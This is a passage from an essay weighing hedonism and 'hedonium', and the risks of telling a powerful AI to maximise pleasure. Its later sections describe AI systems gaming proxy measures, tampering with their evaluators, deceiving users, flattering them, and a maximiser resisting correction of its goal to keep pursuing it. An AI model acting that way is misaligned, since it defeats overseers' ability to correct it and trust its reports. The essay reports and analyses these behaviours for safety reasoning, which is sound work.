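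Premise 2 relies on both hedonism and adding up pleasure across beings, so a person who recoils from the butterflies may be objecting to the adding up rather than to hedonism. A fairer test of hedonism would compare one minute of the butterfly's delight with one minute of a scientist's delight at a discovery, and stipulate that the two feel equally good. A hedonist has to call them equally valuable. Many people would disagree, but that conclusion is much less repellent than a universe of butterflies.

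She can also reject premise 1 and say that our imagination misleads us. We picture a small insect with faint feelings, but the case involves an enormous total of real pleasure. This is a fair point about the butterfly, but it doesn't help much with the man on the loop, because his joy is easy to imagine.

A more cautious hedonist might say that pleasure is valuable only as part of something like a life. She would then have to explain why, probably by appealing to another good, such as growth or memory. Depending on what she counts as a life, she might also have to say that the pleasures of simple animals are worthless.

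Pain raises a further problem for her view. If a looped moment of joy has no value because it belongs to no life, a looped moment of agony should do no harm for the same reason, and hardly anyone would accept that. She could treat pain differently from pleasure, as many suffering-focused thinkers do, or concede that the looped joy has some value. The concession seems more natural for a single loop than for a universe of them, and she could still hold that the loop lacks other goods.

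### Haydn and the oyster

The philosopher Roger Crisp, who defends hedonism, devised one of the hardest challenges to it. An angel offers a soul waiting in heaven a choice of two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who was cheerful and successful and died at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which feels only a mild pleasure, rather like floating drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

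In an example with invented numbers, Haydn enjoys 10 units of pleasure a year, or 770 over his life, and the oyster enjoys a tenth of a unit a year. The oyster's total overtakes Haydn's after 7,700 years. If the soul cares only about how much pleasure it will feel, it should then choose the oyster. If Trammell is right that the most efficient pleasure could be mild, hedonium might be quite similar to the oyster, though it sounds far more exciting.

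John Stuart Mill would answer that some pleasures are of a higher kind, and that no quantity of the oyster's pleasure could equal Haydn's. If the higher pleasures simply feel better, Mill has to explain why no amount of the lower ones could be worth as much. If something else makes them higher, he seems to be counting something other than pleasure as good, even though he calls it pleasure.

A hedonist can instead question our reaction. Nobody has much feeling for the difference between 7,700 years and 7.7 million. We also tend to imagine being bored inside the shell, although an oyster can't be bored. Pearce's remark that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long suggests that unvarying pleasure need not be tedious. But the soul is worried about what the oyster's life lacks, not about whether the oyster would object. Haydn doesn't complain about his life either, so a lack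 of complaints gives the soul no reason to choose one life over the other.

People who believe in several goods have their own difficulty with lopsided lives. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) considers a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain, but with as much knowledge, friendship and other such goods as one likes. He finds it plausible that once the pain reaches a certain amount, no quantity of these goods can raise the life's value above some fixed limit. Hedonists get this result automatically, since they don't count the other goods.

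Their opponents could apply the limit only to lives with at least P units of pain. But suppose two scholars feel no pleasure, and one suffers exactly P while the other suffers slightly less. If both keep learning, the second scholar's life can become arbitrarily good, while the first's can never pass the limit. Pummer calls this "hypersensitivity" and finds it very hard to believe that such a small difference in pain could matter so much. He shows that requiring some pleasure as well only moves the problem to another pair of nearly identical lives.

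There could instead be a limit on how much value the other goods can add to any life, say 10,000 units. Haydn's life would then be worth at most 10,770 units, and the oyster's life would be worth more after 107,700 years. To avoid choosing the oyster, one would have to limit the value of mild pleasure too.

### Nozick's machine and the people who refused it

In 1974, Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that gives its user the feeling of writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain. She doesn't know she is in the machine. Nozick expected most people to refuse it, which would suggest that they want something besides pleasant experience.

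Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, sets out the most plausible form of the argument as two inferences. First, most people prefer reality, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. Second, the best explanation of why it matters to them is that contact with reality is good for a person. Experimenters have mainly attacked the first inference, by looking for other reasons why people refuse.

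One candidate is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested it by reversing the story. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine being told that they had spent their whole lives in a machine by mistake and could now leave. Some were told nothing about their real lives, some that they were really prisoners, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

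*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) tested Nozick's original story and then tried to offer a less biased one. In the new story, Weijers's students advised a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) changed the story so that Boris's two options were equally pleasant. Weijers later tested new versions on American adults recruited online and reported the results in workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018).

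| Experimenter | Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | Nozick's original | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for an unknown life | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay or leave for prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay or leave for wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equal pleasure | 81 | 10% |
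| Weijers, 2018 | Enter a more enjoyable machine | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 68% |

Rowland gives 82 as the number of people who advised Boris in Weijers's version, but Weijers's own figure of 77 fits the percentage better.

De Brigard concludes that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he offers risk aversion as another explanation and points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. His original groups were very small, so the gap between 46 and 50 per cent amounts to a single student. Attachment to a familiar life also can't explain why 54 per cent would leave the machine for a life they knew nothing about, and they may have been attracted by reality itself.

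Status quo bias doesn't explain all of the difference between Weijers's first two results either. He attributes about 16 percentage points to removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to dividing Boris's past equally between the machine and reality. Choosing for a stranger probably reduces status quo bias too. Some of the irrelevant details concern trust in the machine. Buscicchi reports that about a third of the people who refused the machine in Nozick's original story had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

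Even after all these changes, 45 per cent of Weijers's students advised Boris to choose a much less enjoyable life because it was real. The other 55 per cent were not necessarily hedonists. As Rowland observes, they could value both pleasure and reality, and think a large gain in pleasure was worth the loss of reality. When he made the pleasure equal, 73 of his 81 participants chose reality.

Buscicchi thinks Rowland's version is unfair because people can choose reality without giving up any pleasure. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters, and both lives contain 100 units of it. If she allows a 1 per cent chance that reality is worth another 10 units, the life in reality has an expected value of 100.1. She should choose it even though she is almost certain that hedonism is true. Rowland also didn't let people say that the lives were equally good, but he did ask them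 to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. So the experiment is good evidence that his participants rejected hedonism, though it doesn't show that they were right.

Philosophers may not be much better judges. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* presents evidence that they are subject to the same biases. According to Buscicchi, the philosophers in Löhr's study were only slightly more consistent than other people across stories, and no better at accepting what the stories stipulated.

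Weijers's later results suggest that some of people's apparent preference for reality is attachment to particular people. When family and friends had already entered their own machines, acceptance rose from 42 to 68 per cent, even though the user would meet only simulated versions of them. This doesn't show that hedonism is true, because wanting to be with one's actual friends instead of convincing imitations is a preference for something besides pleasure.

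All these machines supplied adventures and apparent friendships, so a person who accepted one could still recoil from the man on the loop. The objection about reality also applies differently to hedonium, which would have no beliefs and so could not be deceived. In another experiment that Buscicchi describes, Hindriks and Douven offered people a harmless daily pill that would make nearly all their experiences pleasant. About 53 per cent would take it, compared with 29 per cent who would enter a machine. The pill leaves people in their own world with their own friends, so this result somewhat supports Pearce's belief that the public would find a higher hedonic set-point easier to accept than hedonium.

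### What a second identical experience adds

Hedonium might consist of the same experience repeated a trillion times. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than share one. If the universe is large enough, every possible human experience may already occur somewhere. If identical experiences counted as one, relieving someone's pain would then never reduce the amount of pain, because the same pain would continue elsewhere.

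Bostrom also imagines duplicating a brain gradually, and argues that the number of identical experiences can be a fraction. An engineer who wanted to maximise pleasure would therefore need a rule for when a second set of circuits counts as a second mind. Even if copies are separate experiences, someone might think each new copy adds less value than the last.

If the first copy of a joy is worth p and each later copy is worth a fraction r of the one before, n copies are worth p(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹), which never exceeds p/(1 − r). With r = 0.9, a trillion copies are worth less than ten times as much as the first, so a galaxy of identical joys would be almost pointless. But if the same formula applied to pain, a trillion identical agonies would be less than ten times as bad as one, which few people could accept. The formula is plausible only for pleasure, and even there a hedonist can fairly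 ask why a second person's joy should count for less just because someone else has felt the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, gives a different reason to want variety. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that human values have many parts, and that losing even one could ruin the future. One example is boredom, our wish not to do the same thing for ever. A mind that lacked boredom but had nearly every other human value might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. In an earlier essay, he recalls a futurist who predicted pills that would reproduce the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he wouldn't take them, because he wanted the discoveries as well as the joy.

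A hedonist can accept this as a description of what people want but deny that all of it is worth wanting. She can say that novelty is good only because it prevents boredom, an unpleasant feeling that engineers could remove. She can add that our desires evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, so the number of things we want is no guide to how many things are good. The same doubt applies to our desire for pleasure, unless we know directly from experiencing pleasure that it is good.

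People who value novelty also have to say how different two experiences must be to count as novel. If any difference is enough, a maximiser could satisfy them by giving each butterfly a slightly different spot on its wing. Haydn wrote more than 100 symphonies, and they differ in more important ways than by a single note. A good measure of novelty would have to capture differences of that kind, probably by drawing on other values, such as beauty or understanding, to tell which differences matter.

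### Happiness machines as a triumph or a waste

Doctors and teachers can help people today without deciding whether pleasure is the only good, because health and education tend to improve lives on any plausible theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that this agreement between theories is an accident of our present circumstances. A civilisation that can design new kinds of beings could fill the future with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. That future could lose almost everything of value if knowledge, friendship and achievement are what make a life good. But if only conscious experience matters, a future of striving and friendship could waste vast resources that might have supported happiness machines.

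They raise the same problem about variety. A future of identical lives, each as good as a single life can be, might be close to ideal or almost worthless, depending on whether variety matters. The people living in it might all be content, so they would be unable to tell from their own experience that they had made a mistake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by the gambles one should take to reach it. In the earlier invented example, a human civilisation produces 200 units of pleasure a year and hedonium produces 100,000 from the same energy. If extinction counts as zero, a classical utilitarian should prefer a 1 per cent chance of hedonium and a 99 per cent chance of extinction to a guaranteed human civilisation. Someone who thinks happiness machines are worth only a hundredth as much as a rich human future should prefer a 2 per cent chance of that human future and a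 98 per cent chance of extinction to a guarantee of the machines.

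## What happens if a powerful AI is given one thing to maximise

In most hedonium scenarios, a very capable AI makes the hedonium because its designers have told it to produce as much pleasure as possible. Whether hedonium is good and whether it is safe to give an AI that instruction are separate questions. A convinced hedonist can think a universe of hedonium would be the best possible outcome and still refuse to switch the AI on, because she expects it to produce something else. Her opponents can't refute hedonism by listing ways the AI might fail, since an AI told to maximise knowledge or friendship could fail in many of the same ways.

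### Writing down what pleasure is

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that no programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms. A programmer who wants an AI to pursue happiness ultimately has to define it in terms of arithmetic operations and the contents of memory locations, not just other human ideas such as enjoyment or flourishing.

The AI will then look for the arrangement of matter that fits the definition and uses the fewest resources. Bostrom describes how an AI that makes euphoric digital minds might do this. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuits and leave out memory, perception, language and planning. It might ignore the fine detail of how neurons work, let many minds share most of their machinery, or replace calculations it often repeats with a table of stored answers. Each shortcut frees resources for more minds, so the AI will take every one that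 its definition of pleasure allows.

An AI told to maximise pleasure will produce hedonium if its definition of pleasure is correct, but if the definition is slightly too loose, one of the shortcuts will remove the feeling and leave the machinery running. Suppose pleasure consists in carrying out a certain calculation. A table of stored answers gives the same output without the calculation, so the two would count as equally blissful under a definition based only on inputs and outputs.

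The AI might understand that this was a mistake. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on such failures, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile and which manipulates their facial muscles to do it. The AI knows that its designers meant something else, but its goal is only to produce smiles.

The EA Forum's entry on hedonium refers readers to Stuart Armstrong's *Hedonium's semantic problem* (2015). Armstrong begins with a deliberately naive design, a program that keeps raising a number called "My_happiness" and repeatedly outputs the statement that it has ultimate happiness. He then imagines that the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swap meanings. The same output would now mean that the program has ultimate suffering, although the program hasn't changed. Only the labels connect the program with happiness, so it is no more hedonium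 than a drawing of a happy face is.

Armstrong concludes that in real hedonium an outsider could work out what each part meant even if all the labels were scrambled. If a designer renamed the program's memories "spatulas", an analyst should still be able to identify them as memories from how the program stored, retrieved and used them. A program that did this for memory, expectation and a sense of self would be large. Endless copying is also a problem because expectations sometimes turn out wrong, but if the same happy minute runs a trillion times, each expectation in it is either always right or always wrong. Armstrong suspects that only agents who really interact with their surroundings would pass his test, and he would hesitate to call a universe of very happy agents hedonium.

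One reader replied that having meaningful symbols may be different from having experiences, and that an animal could be as happy as a person. This seems right, since a toothache doesn't obviously refer to anything, and changing the English language wouldn't make it pleasant. Armstrong's argument is therefore very effective against hedonium that consists of labels, but less effective against hedonium that copies whatever process makes up pleasure in a brain, though the AI would still have to know which process that was.

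If the stripped-down minds felt nothing, a classical utilitarian would have turned the reachable universe into something worthless. A lexical negative utilitarian would have much less to regret, because unfeeling matter doesn't suffer. They might never find out that the minds felt nothing, because the AI's instruments would still indicate success.

### A good measure under strong selection

Now suppose the designers have a pleasure meter that reads correctly for 9,999 of every 10,000 designs. The true pleasure of those designs is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The remaining design in each 10,000 feels nothing but makes the meter show 100. The AI tries n designs at random and builds the one with the highest reading.

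The chance that all n designs give correct readings is 0.9999ⁿ. In that case the AI builds the best of them, whose pleasure averages 10n/(n + 1). Otherwise it builds a design that feels nothing, so the average true pleasure of its choice is 0.9999ⁿ × 10n/(n + 1).

| Designs tried | Average reading of the chosen design | Its average true pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
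| 100 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 18.6 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 66.9 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

A modest search works very well with this meter, but a search of 100,000 designs almost always finds one of the rare designs that get a falsely high reading. Someone who saw only the readings would think the largest search had been the most successful.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large values of the true goal. As such errors become more common, strong optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. If each misleading design in the example contained 100 units of pain instead of no feeling, an AI that tried 10,000 designs would choose one with an average value of about −60.

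*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows more generally, in a mathematical model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a stand-in for the true goal causes a catastrophe unless its designers have supplied an astronomical amount of information about what they want. An agent with limited abilities can improve on the present using the same stand-in. The table shows the same pattern, with the best result at about 100 designs.

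A hedonist might answer that her goal is unusually simple because she needs only a correct description of pleasure, which might be short, while someone who also values friendship, knowledge and beauty has to describe them all. She could be right, but someone would still have to find that description, and an AI given a slightly wrong one would be maximising a stand-in for pleasure.

Not every measure fails this way, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges, and stronger optimisation doesn't always make the result worse. The paper recommends testing a measure under the same kind of selection it will later guide. This is good advice for most measures, but testing a measure of hedonium would require an independent way to check how much pleasure a design contains, which the designers lacked when they turned to a meter.

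*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a mild case in which OpenAI researchers trained a language model to write summaries that human raters would prefer. On news articles, the model copied whole sentences 98 per cent of the time, and the raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people 84 per cent of the time. The raters probably preferred them partly because copying is easy to check, so those who looked mainly for that could work quickly. The researchers had wanted the model to learn a different idea of quality, but the copying did little harm, and 29 of the 30 news summaries they checked were accurate.

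### When the sign is wrong

The same project had a stranger accident. Its training method rewarded text that raters liked and penalised text that strayed too far from natural language. While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote fluently but was now trained to get the lowest possible ratings. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever text it was given to continue. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only when it had finished. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls the result "maximally bad output" and suggests that any rater should have been able to stop the training.

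The accident did no lasting damage, and anyone who read a page of the output could see that something was wrong. A reversed sign would be harder to spot in hedonium, because a block of dolorium might look the same from outside. An AI that can produce the most pleasure per joule probably also has most of the knowledge it needs to produce the most pain.

In an essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls this scenario SignFlip and considers it the simplest example of a near miss, an AI goal that is almost the intended one but produces great suffering because of a small error. He hopes it is unrealistic. Computer memory can correct its own random errors, and independent teams can write the goal separately and compare results. But people do make such slips. In 2016 a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff meant to call a hacker's email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The hackers got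 into the campaign chairman's account, which would not have happened if the staffer had typed nonsense instead.

The effect of a wrong sign depends on what the goal includes.

| What the AI should maximise | With the right sign | With the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus pain | Hedonium | Dolorium |
| Freedom from pain | A universe without suffering | Dolorium |
| Pleasure alone | Hedonium, whatever pain it takes to make it | A universe without pleasure |

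Classical and negative utilitarians thus have the same worst case. Tomasik half-jokingly says that SignFlip may be the only good argument for counting happiness and ignoring suffering. An AI that counted only happiness would never seek out pain, but it would also have no reason to avoid causing it.

In his other example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, so it builds brains with something like severe depression or schizophrenia. Each region of space would contain far less suffering than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. But the more efficiently it makes minds, the more of them suffer, and hedonium is by definition the most efficient case. Tomasik estimates from neuron counts that a computer might simulate about 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. If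 people persuaded the AI to value cows highly, it could fill the same space with many more minds, and a flaw in their design would then do more harm.

Tomasik also gives a rough argument against writing concern for suffering into an AI. Suppose that the future will contain only a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that tries to reduce suffering can remove at most that millionth, whereas an AI that maximises suffering because of a sign error in its goal would add nearly all the rest. If the chance of such an error is greater than one in a million, the attempt does more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on the question. The argument matters much less to a classical utilitarian, who stands to gain a universe of hedonium. If pleasure and pain can be produced equally efficiently, a one-in-a-million chance of dolorium hardly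 changes her expected total.

Tomasik is also not sure that near misses are worse overall than complete failures. An AI that cared only about paperclips might simulate minds in agony for its own research, and nothing in its goal would discourage it.

Yudkowsky suggests keeping AI designs far from this kind of error. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* first considers a decoy. Designers could add a term to the AI's goal that makes one harmless thing the worst possible event, such as a piece of paper with a particular meaningless number on it. If the goal's sign later flipped, the AI would fill the universe with such papers instead of torment. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, since the AI would realise that the papers were a danger only because its goal mentioned them, and would have a reason to leave the decoy out of any successor it built.

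His preferred solution is to leave the dangerous information out. An early AI could have a limited task and avoid any effect its operators hadn't approved, without containing a description of what people consider worse than death. People labelling examples for it could use one label for death and anything worse. One reader objected that such an AI would refuse to let a person in agony die. The solution is also difficult for a classical utilitarian, because pain is half of what she wants the AI to count. If she leaves pain out, her AI is less dangerous if its goal has the wrong sign, but it will ignore any suffering it causes.

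### Threats against a hedonist AI

An AI could define and measure pleasure correctly, and maximise it rather than pain, and still be open to blackmail. One commenter on Reflective Disequilibrium argued that futures with a lot of hedonium are also the ones most likely to contain a lot of dolorium, because rivals can get resources by threatening to create pain only if some powerful group cares about pleasure and pain.

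Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hedonist AI controls 100 units of matter and a rival controls 10. The rival, which only wants matter, threatens to turn its 10 units into dolorium unless the AI hands over x units. If hedonium and dolorium are equally efficient, the AI's total is 100 − 10 = 90 if it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, and 100 − x if it complies. It should therefore hand over anything less than 10 units. If it weighted suffering ten times as heavily as pleasure, refusing would leave it with a total of zero, so it would hand over almost everything it had. An AI that wanted only paperclips would ignore the threat.

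Another commenter asked whether promises of extreme pleasure would be as common as threats of extreme pain. In this example they would not be. The rival could offer to turn its 10 units into hedonium, and the AI would again hand over as many as 10 units in return. But the rival would have to use up all its matter to keep the promise, so it could never end up with more than it started with, whereas a threat that works uses none of its matter because the rival doesn't have to carry it out.

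If a threat fails, the rival has to waste its own matter carrying it out or admit that it was bluffing. An AI that everyone knew would never give in might therefore receive no threats. But an AI that compares totals each time it is threatened will give in, and Arbital warns that designers might not be sure they had built one that could resist. If an AI contains a full description of what it values, that description also identifies the most effective threat against it.

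### Why a mistake might last

Engineers usually fix a faulty program and run it again. *Superintelligence 12* explains that this is impossible after what Bostrom calls a "malignant" failure, one that involves human extinction. Such a failure also requires a great deal of success first, because an incompetent AI could not cause it.

Even if people were still around to correct a maximiser, it would have a reason to stop them. With a new goal, it would make less of whatever it now maximises, so it would count the change as a loss by its current goal. The guide quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks such fears project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence and points out that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is right that intelligence alone doesn't bring a desire to dominate, but this AI already has a goal that takes matter and energy. It could take ours to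 pursue that goal, without wanting power for its own sake.

Asking for a limited amount of hedonium might not solve the problem. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always use more resources to become more certain that there are ten. An AI told to convert one planet into hedonium and then stop could likewise keep using resources to check that it had finished.

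How long people have to correct a mistake in the AI's goal depends on how far its probes are travelling. Suppose the probes leave at 99 per cent of the speed of light, and people later discover an error and send a correction by radio. To reach a star 10 light-years away before the probes do, the message has to leave within about 37 days of the launch. For a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, people have about 25,000 years. The correction would work only if the probes were built to accept it, and probes that accept messages from home might also accept a forged one.

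Whether suffering is permanent matters even to classical utilitarians. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, observe that classical utilitarians might accept a period when miserable lives outnumbered happy ones if enough happy lives came later, but not if the overall balance were negative across everyone who would ever live.

### How far today's models resemble this AI

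The AI in these scenarios compares all its options by a single explicit quantity. Developers instead train today's language models on huge amounts of human writing and then reward the answers that people or automatic checks score highly, so no programmer has to define happiness.

In *Dialogue*, a 2026 conversation, the AI researcher known as davidad claims that recent models have learned a general idea of what it means to be good and no longer just mirror human values. He still thinks ability and morality are separable in principle, but says that in practice the most efficient way to make a system capable involves learning almost all human concepts and making them more coherent. If he is right, a future AI asked to make people happy would be much less likely to mistake a table of stored answers for joy.

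His partner in the conversation denies that people or models have found such an idea. He says models give contradictory answers about which policies are good, depending on how the question is asked. davidad concedes that models still often try to deceive their users. Even a model that had the right idea of happiness might not act on it, as the AI that manipulates people's faces illustrates.

There is better evidence on how models respond to being scored. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys cases in which models score well without doing what their developers want. Some give needlessly long answers or tell users what they want to hear. Others present reasoning that doesn't match how they reached the answer, or tamper with the system that evaluates them. Early in training, a higher score tends to mean a better answer. As optimisation gets stronger, models move towards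 kinds of answer that the scoring system has rarely encountered, and superficial features start to decide the score.

This closely resembles the example of the pleasure meter, and it shows that the problem occurs in real systems that nobody programmed with a single goal. It is much weaker evidence that a model would go on pursuing a score outside training, let alone across galaxies, and it is almost no evidence about sign errors or blackmail. It may also be too reassuring about hedonium, because people can read a model's answer and see that it is bad, but they may have no similar way to check hedonium.

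One reader of *Superintelligence* argued that a sensibly designed mind would not combine everything it cares about into a single objective. People have many aims and, as the economist Herbert Simon observed, usually settle for an answer that is good enough. Another reader replied that human minds are messy products of evolution, and that someone designing a mind from scratch could simply give it one goal. Neither considered who would want to do this. Most developers have no reason to, but a strict classical utilitarian has a theory that specifies exactly what that goal should be.

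### Reasons to wait, and the other single target

A classical utilitarian can take all these dangers seriously and conclude that she should wait. Waiting 1,000 years would lose her only about one in four million reachable galaxies. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing everything by more than one in four million, as almost any precaution should.

The same arithmetic could lead her AI to accept lesser harms. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence with a classical utilitarian goal that needs robots to settle space. If the quickest robots to build contain parts that suffer, the AI might use them rather than spend time on a painless design. If each year of delay loses about one galaxy, a delay of 100 years loses about 100. The AI would go ahead if it expected the robots' suffering to count for less than 100 galaxies of bliss. It might also simulate people in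 distress to learn how pleasure and pain work, and treat their suffering as a minor loss. As one remedy, Sotala and Gloor mention Pearce's idea of minds that run on gradients of bliss, which might do the same work without suffering.

Suffering-focused thinkers would face the same problems if they told an AI to minimise suffering, because that is also a single target. The most literal way to minimise suffering is to kill everyone who can suffer. If suffering were carelessly defined, the AI might remove the signs of pain and leave the pain itself, for example by making its victims unable to scream. A sign error in its goal would produce dolorium, as it would with a classical utilitarian goal. The AI could also never be completely sure that no suffering remained anywhere, so it would always have a reason to build more sensors, even on the scale of galaxies. But it would at least have no reason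 to fill space with new minds, so it would avoid Tomasik's scenario of a universe filled with accidentally depressed minds.

Sotala and Gloor think it is much easier to give an AI a goal that merely avoids a terrible future than one that secures everything people value. They suggest research on a fallback goal, which would be simpler and less ambitious and would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks. They warn against making the reduction of suffering the fallback goal, because other powerful AIs could then create suffering to coerce the AI. It would also be hard to get people with very different values to agree on what counts as failing the safety checks.

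## Dividing the universe between the rival views

People who cannot agree on a single goal for an AI might still agree to divide the galaxies between them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests converting almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but keeping the Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants.

### A preserve the size of a galaxy

According to *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Bostrom suggests this division while discussing an AI whose only instruction is to do what is morally right, even if that means turning us into hedonium. The AI would convert a hundred billion galaxies but leave our own to people, who could build civilisations there that last for billions of years.

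The Milky Way has at least 10^11 stars, and Bostrom estimates that about 10^20 are within reach, so its share is roughly one in a billion. This is higher than its share by number of galaxies, one in a hundred billion, because the Milky Way is larger than most. A classical utilitarian would lose about as much by giving it up as by launching the probes four years late.

Bostrom concedes that anyone who prefers the preserve does not always put morality first, but he thinks such a person can still give it great weight. Häggström doubts this. He imagines Bostrom writing the last line of the AI's program and choosing between a universe of hedonium and the same universe with the Milky Way set aside as a preserve. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so Häggström thinks that what happens elsewhere is irrelevant to judging it. He suggests that pointing to all the hedonium elsewhere may be like excusing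 a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. Perhaps 10^24 beings would thrive in the preserve, whereas hedonium could have supported 10^45 even happier ones for about as long. On these illustrative figures, Bostrom would forgo 10^21 happier beings for every one he kept, and Häggström asks whether that would be far worse than every other immoral act in our planet's history.

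A classical utilitarian has to agree with him. If the other galaxies contain H units of pleasure under both plans, H cancels out when she compares the totals. The fraction would matter only if each extra galaxy of pleasure were worth less than the one before, which she denies.

Bostrom's preference makes more sense for someone who cares about two things. If he traded human lives against hedonium at a fixed rate, he would keep every galaxy for humans or none, since the trade-off is much the same in each. Keeping exactly one implies that he cares enormously about the first galaxy for humans and hardly at all about the second. Häggström could reply that Bostrom then follows morality everywhere except where he badly wants something else. But Häggström admits he shares the preference and says he doesn't know what he would choose.

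Readers discussed the objection in the comments on *Superintelligence 24*, a 2015 post by Katja Grace for an online reading group. One reader, who was "mildly shocked" by Häggström, gave three reasons for keeping the preserve, including that we might still be unsure about morality even after the AI had thought about it for a long time. Another of the three was that the universe might be infinite, so one more galaxy of pleasure would add nothing to an infinite total. A second reader answered that no finite action would then matter, and that this was too much to accept for the sake of saving the preserve.

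The third reason is that people may be more likely to build the AI correctly if they expect their descendants to keep something. This reason should appeal even to a classical utilitarian. If the preserve reduces total pleasure by a billionth, promising it is worthwhile as long as the promise raises the chance of success by more than one part in a billion. In Häggström's scenario, however, everyone has already cooperated and only the last line of the program remains. At that point, somebody who values only pleasure would have a reason to break the promise.

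### Pearce's island of thinking minds

Pearce calls his compromise "theoretically inelegant" but effective in practice. A utilitronium shockwave would start outside the region where posthumans live and convert everything within our cosmic horizon except a negligible island, or archipelago, of minds on gradients of bliss. He expects most people who refuse conversion for themselves to be indifferent to matter outside their own world. He thinks most would shrug if asked today whether they would mind a rock on the far side of the Moon becoming utilitronium.

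Unlike Bostrom's preserve, the island need not be a whole galaxy, and its size would affect what its inhabitants noticed. Nearly everything visible to the naked eye belongs to the Milky Way, so under Bostrom's plan the night sky would look almost the same. The Andromeda galaxy would not fade for about five million years, the time needed for probes to reach it and for its last unobstructed light to travel back. If the island were just our solar system, the nearest stars could begin to dim within decades.

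Pearce is probably right about the rock, but a person who doesn't mind losing one rock might still object to losing four billion galaxies, perhaps because she wants her descendants to explore them or thinks some are too beautiful to dismantle. The compromise also offers little to people who believe that knowledge and friendship are good wherever they occur. They may be content with their own lives on the island and still regard the hedonium around it as an immense waste.

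### Trading galaxies

In *Moral Trade*, Ord describes exchanges that leave both parties thinking that the world is a better place or that they have better satisfied their moral obligations. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post about Ord's idea, gives an everyday example. One person is a vegetarian and the other gives part of her salary to poor people abroad. Neither shares the other's concern, but the vegetarian agrees to start donating if the donor gives up meat. Each makes a personal sacrifice but thinks the trade is worth it. They have to trust each other to keep their word.

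Galaxies could be much easier to trade than meals. Hedonists might own half of every galaxy, and humanists, who mainly want a good future for people, might own the other half. The hedonists could then trade their half of the Milky Way for the humanists' half of all the other galaxies. The hedonists would almost double their pleasure, and the humanists would get all of the galaxy they care about most.

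Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, describe a similar division, with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a total utilitarian one everywhere else. They think even a small minority might be able to reach such a deal by trading, because the parties value different things. Some people care more about our solar system than about distant galaxies, or want resources soon to benefit people already alive, while others don't mind where their resources are or when they get them. Groups may also differ in their attitude to risk, which matters because even an advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy.

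Very capable AI could remove some of the obstacles. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it could enforce contracts strictly, which would make trust less important, and search for deals with almost no effort. They mostly imagine people bargaining before anyone has spread far into space, so the parties would trade claims to galaxies nobody had reached. Bargaining early also helps because people who are not yet rich may be satisfied with goods they soon have enough of, but once they have those goods, they may want as many galaxies as possible.

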